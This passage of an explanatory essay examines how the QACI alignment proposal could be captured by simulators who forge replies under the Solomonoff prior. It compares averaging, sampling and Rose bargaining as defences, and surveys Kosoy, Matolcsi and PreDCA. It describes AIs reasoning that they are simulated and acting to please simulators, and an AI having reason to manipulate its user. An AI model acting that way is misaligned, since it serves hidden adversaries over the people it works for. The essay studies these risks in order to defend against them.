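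The illustration's largest omission is the decoding programs. A decoder for a simulated Earth might have to find the simulators' computer and then the right file inside the simulation. If this took ten more bits for each of the three blobs, it would cancel the gain from the tape. But the simulators could copy the files to a place that is easy to describe, which might make their decoders shorter and faster than the genuine ones.

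The illustration also assumes that the simulation reproduces the observations exactly. Even one changed character in the copy of Wikipedia would make it a different string. Simulators who approximate too much would produce the wrong text, while those who compute every relevant detail might lose their time advantage. The figure of 30 cells is arbitrary, since nobody knows the length of the shortest tape for our world or for any world with simulators in it.

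### Full weight for whatever reply the formula finds

The formula rescales the weights of the answers at each located question to add up to 1, so a forged answer, like a genuine one, isn't penalized for being hard to find. Suppose the formula locates one question on the real Earth and another on a simulated Earth, and gives them equal weight. The real question leads to a genuine answer with a weight of 10⁻²⁰, and the simulated one leads only to a forged answer with a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰. The forged answer would hardly matter without rescaling, but rescaling gives each answer a weight of 1 at its own location, so the adversary controls half of the total.

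When a question has both genuine and forged replies, rescaling preserves the proportions between their weights. If the genuine reply has a weight of 10⁻²⁰ and the forged one 10⁻¹⁷, the forged reply gets 99.9% of the weight at that location. If the person dies or refuses to answer, even a very late forgery can get all of the weight, because there is no other reply. The formula leaves out a location only when it has no usable reply.

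Removing the rescaling would create a different problem, because worlds would then gain weight when their replies were easy to find. A forger can choose a short reply for that reason, while a person who spends the week on a careful answer has other things to consider, so the genuine reply could lose weight to the forged one.

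## What could protect QACI if some captured hypotheses remain?

If some forged replies get past the guards on blob location, the damage depends on how the formula combines them with the genuine ones. The simplest option in Leake and Persson's formalisation is a weighted average of all the scoring functions. Cleo Nardo, a writer on AI alignment, questioned this in an online exchange with Leake. Nardo assumed that hypotheses with malign replies have 5% of the weight, and considered this conservative. Averaging would let those replies influence every choice. Nardo suggested that the AI instead draw one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and choose the best action under that hypothesis alone. The choice would then be free of malign influence 95% of the time, though Nardo was not sure that this was safer overall.

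Leake had explained earlier in the exchange that the formula averages over all the replies the person might have given because an AI that settled on its single best guess about the person would ignore the rest. Leake gave no answer about sampling in the exchange.

### Averaging and sampling compared

A small example shows how the two methods differ.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine replies (95% of the weight) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
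| Malign replies (5%) | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | 0.855 | 0.886 |

Averaging picks B, as the adversary wants, but B is only 0.02 worse than A by the genuine scores. If there is also an action C that the genuine replies score 0 and the malign replies score 1, its average is 0.05, so averaging rejects it. Sampling, however, has a 5% chance of leaving the whole choice to a malign reply, and the AI might then choose C.

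Neither Nardo nor Leake derives a limit on the harm that averaging allows, but one follows from the fact that every score is between 0 and 1. Let p be the malign share of the weight, A the best action by the genuine scores, and B the action with the highest average. Write g for an action's average genuine score and m for its average malign score. Since B's overall average is at least as high as A's,

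(1 − p) × g(B) + p × m(B) ≥ (1 − p) × g(A) + p × m(A)

The difference m(B) − m(A) cannot exceed 1, so

g(A) − g(B) ≤ p / (1 − p)

| Malign share (p) | Most that averaging can cost, in genuine score | Chance that sampling hands over the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 50% or more | 1 (no protection) | 50% or more |

If the genuine scores measure expected value correctly, a certain loss of 0.05 is no better than a 5% chance of losing everything. Averaging helps because it lets the people who write the genuine replies rule out the worst losses. Suppose they agree on which actions are acceptable and score those 1 and all others 0. If p is the malign share, an acceptable action averages at least 1 − p and an unacceptable one at most p, so averaging picks an acceptable action whenever p is below one half. Scoring the acceptable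 actions between 0.9 and 1 would let people rank them, and averaging would still pick an acceptable action as long as p is below about 47%.

Sampling also makes naive mislocations more dangerous. Arbitrary scores from a gas cloud may cancel out in an average, but if the AI drew that hypothesis, it would take whichever action those arbitrary scores ranked highest. Nardo preferred drawing once at the start to drawing again at each step. If each draw had a 5% chance of picking a malign hypothesis, 20 independent draws would have a 64% chance of picking at least one. QACI's AI chooses only one action, so it would need only one draw.

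If adversaries hold most of the weight, sampling does better than averaging. With a malign share of 99.9%, sampling still leaves a 0.1% chance of a genuine choice, while averaging lets the adversaries decide if they act together. If Christiano's argument is right, malign shares could easily be this large.

Adversaries with different goals are weaker than adversaries who share one, but they can compromise. Suppose genuine replies have 40% of the weight and six hostile groups have 10% each. An action that the genuine replies score 0.9 and the hostile groups score 0 averages 0.36, which beats any action that only one hostile group wants. But a compromise that the genuine replies score 0 and all six hostile groups score 0.8 averages 0.48 and wins.

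### Bargaining between scoring functions

Leake and Persson's alternative to averaging is Rose, a bargaining rule by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. They hoped Rose would make it harder for other scoring functions to threaten "ours".

The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". The rule puts the players in a random order of initiative, calculates what each would get if players gave the others no more than it takes to win their cooperation, and averages the results over all possible orders. Diffractor proved that a player gains nothing from a button that destroys another player's utility by a fixed amount, whatever the other player does. Threats that depend on the other player's behaviour can still work, but their value is roughly proportional to what the threatener gains. For example, a threat that would earn the threatener $10 and cost the victim $100 is worth about $10.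 Diffractor later reported a candidate rule that handles such threats, though much work remained.

Rose bargaining protects against extortion, but an adversary with most of the weight has no need to threaten anyone. The rule also applies to a list of players who can each act, while QACI has a weighted collection of scoring functions, which can't act. Using Rose in QACI would therefore require deciding how weight becomes bargaining power and what happens if the bargaining fails. Some bargaining problems also have several Rose solutions.

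Rose could still be useful because, in a two-player bargaining problem, every Rose solution is at least as good for both players as a coin toss whose winner gets their favourite outcome among those that wouldn't make the other walk away. Sampling is a similar lottery with unequal odds. If somebody extended the result to unequal weights, a minority of genuine hypotheses could do at least as well as under sampling, without the risk of losing everything.

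Leake's dialogue also suggests giving each scoring function a fixed number of votes to divide among the actions, or using something like quadratic voting, where the credits needed to vote for an action rise with the square of the number of votes. Both methods could favour a malign minority. Suppose genuine replies, with 95% of the weight, spread their votes evenly over 1,000 good actions, while malign replies put all of theirs on one. With fixed votes, each good action gets 0.00095 and the malign one gets 0.05. Quadratic voting raises each good action to about 0.03, still below the malign one. To win, the genuine replies would have to concentrate their votes on one action or a few.

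### Can the person's decision theory help?

Leake's main hope against adversaries is that the person inside the interval will work out a good decision theory, a rule for choosing that accounts for what other reasoners will do. The dialogue does not specify one, but the formula in the person's reply can use the world hypothesis α, so it could in principle check whether anyone in that hypothesis is simulating Earth and score the actions accordingly.

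This could defeat extortion. The real person cannot tell whether they are a simulated copy, so simulators might try to influence them by threatening to hurt the copies. But the person can write a formula that ignores such threats in every hypothesis. Simulators who foresee this have no reason to make the threats.

Forgery works differently, because simulators who replace the reply with their own get their share of the average whatever the real person decides. The person could instead offer them a deal, giving high scores to actions that also serve the simulators' goals if the simulators leave other replies alone. The reply can refer to values that no computer could calculate, so the offer could even depend on what the simulators really do in their own world. But simulators who expect a large share of the average from forgery would demand a large share of the future in return.

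QACI also cannot rely on a person whom the simulators compute, because they can change that person's memories or simply replace the reply.

Even an unaltered person might end up helping the simulators. In Leake's dialogue, one character says that people who realise they exist only inside a hypothesis should try to influence the more real world that contains them, usually by cooperating with whatever that world seems to be doing. The character trusts people who understand this to act correctly. But on a simulated Earth, the containing world belongs to the simulators, so this advice could lead the person to serve them.

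### Would a different prior be enough?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematical theory of learning, argues that the problem extends far beyond Solomonoff's prior. Kosoy imagines a highly intelligent being that wakes without memories in front of seven wizards, who ask it to save their world. The being wonders why it is in this position rather than a milkmaid's. The best explanation seems to be that simulators in some simple universe have chosen to imitate the point of view of whoever has the most power to change things, so the being sets out to please the simulators.

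According to Kosoy, this reasoning requires only three things: a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to study which civilisations might exist, and hypotheses that directly predict the reasoner's own observations. Each such hypothesis must include a reading rule, which Kosoy calls a "bridge rule", and simulators can make theirs short. Kosoy expects neural networks and priors that favour fast programs to have the same weakness. QACI's hypotheses start from whole worlds, but the decoders that find the files serve the same purpose as bridge rules.

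David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* gives an argument that does not even require the simulators to live in a simpler world. In its main example, humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether its president, ten years later, will approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to them. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations that take little compute to run. It expects the simulators to favour the aliens and to show it a satisfied president only if humanity gives in, so it predicts that the president will approve of having given in.

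On this account, the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more copies. Running many copies would help them less in QACI, because a decoder needs extra bits to single out one copy. But a new prior would not remove the problem by itself. For example, a prior built from a person's beliefs, which is Leake's later idea, would include whatever probability that person gives to being in a simulation.

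Matolcsi's own remedy is to decide by expected value instead of probability. Suppose a decision has a 99% chance of taking place in a small simulation, where it affects one unit of value, and a 1% chance of taking place in an unsimulated world, where it affects a million. The unsimulated world contributes 10,000 units to the expected stakes, and the simulation contributes 0.99. Someone who cares about the total should therefore act as if the world were unsimulated, even if they believe it is probably simulated. Matolcsi allows exceptions for very large simulations and for simulators who offer rewards in their own world.

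This changes the question from what people should believe to what they should do. Even if they should take the prior's simulators seriously, as Wyeth thought before writing *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, that doesn't mean they should do what the simulators want.

QACI's scoring functions don't allow this correction, because each can range from 0 to 1 however little is at stake in its world. Leake and Persson considered asking the person for a utility function, which rates outcomes instead of actions. The AI might then give "hijacked sims" less influence because it cannot "steer much future" in them. But they did not know how to achieve this, or whether it would help much.

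One reason for doubt is that every hypothesis supplies its own reply. A forged reply would contain a forged utility function, which could assign 1 to any outcome in which the AI takes the simulators' preferred action and 0 to every other outcome. Someone replying to Kosoy made a similar point about AI in general. An agent that already has values can discount malign hypotheses because little that it values depends on them, but this protection is lost if the agent has to learn its values by using a prior that includes those hypotheses to find a human.

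The AI is also unlikely to correct the prior, because QACI makes the weights on worlds part of its goal. An AI that discovered that hostile civilisations held most of the weight would have learned something about its goal but would have no reason to change that goal. Some people expect advanced AIs to use common sense at first and adopt a formal prior only after considering problems like this one, but in QACI the goal already includes the prior.

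### Excluding simulations

A more direct remedy is to have the AI assume with certainty that it is not in a simulation, which requires defining a simulation. Matolcsi considers an oracle that assumes all of humanity exists, but simulators can satisfy this condition by simulating the whole Earth.

In QACI, the definition would have to distinguish between two kinds of starting tape. One holds instructions that set up our physics and run it. The other sets up a different world, whose inhabitants build a computer that runs our physics. Both use one computation to produce another, but in the second case agents control the process. A test would therefore have to recognise agents. If our own world were a simulation, the test would also exclude the right hypothesis.

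Jessica Taylor's work on benign induction (prediction that agents inside the hypotheses cannot steer) includes the idea of a predictor that makes the anthropic update itself. A version for QACI might multiply each world's weight by the chance that someone there would launch an AI with this formula. The real Earth would then gain some of the weight that simulators gain by choosing their targets. But simulators could raise their own weight by launching many such AIs.

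### PreDCA and "QACI 2"

In Kosoy's own proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI looks for the agent that caused it to exist, rather than for a file. It checks that this agent is the intended user, works out what the user values, and helps. The AI's hypotheses describe the physical world without bridge rules, which Kosoy thinks removes the malign hypotheses' enormous advantage, though not the hypotheses themselves. A confidence threshold, which makes the AI pause when plausible hypotheses conflict, might then protect against those that remain. A critic replied that, for this to work with a threshold of one in a billion, the true hypothesis could be at most about 30 bits longer than the malign ones, and doubted that removing bridge rules would narrow the gap that much.

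Martín Soto, in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, doubted that PreDCA could tell which computations are actually running in the world. For example, one program might try to prove a formal system consistent while another tries to prove it inconsistent. They cannot both succeed, so the output of one gives information about the other even if nobody runs the other. Kosoy replied that a real person produces many outputs besides the final one, which distinguish the person from a bare calculation with the same result.

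Soto also asked whether simulators could alter a simulated world so that they counted as the user and the real user did not. Kosoy answered that the AI would count every agent with a close enough causal connection to it as a user, and would discard any hypothesis with no user or more than one. To match what the AI observes, a simulation has to compute the user's responses to the AI, so the user would still count. Kosoy was more concerned about simulations so rough that the user no longer registered as an agent. Kosoy hoped to turn these informal arguments into a theorem, much as cryptographers prove, under stated assumptions, that a protocol resists every attack.

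QACI has no rule against hypotheses that contain a second agent. A hypothesis that contains both a person and a simulator keeps its full weight if the files and the signature match. A rule against second agents would require a mathematical definition of an agent, which Leake avoided needing by locating strings of bits instead.

Leake later mentioned, in the exchange with Nardo, a possible "QACI 2" that would be closer to PreDCA. It would identify the person as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. Aliens could no longer capture the formula just by producing a copy of the question file. But simulators also interact with the computers they simulate, so the formula might find them instead of the person. And if it pointed to the user after the AI's launch, the AI would again have a reason to manipulate that user.

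Leake wrote that "QACI 2" might appear fairly soon but does not seem to have published it. The 2023 formalisation remains the most complete public version of QACI, and the 2026 version of *Malign Prior Arguments* lists no post about QACI among its main entries.
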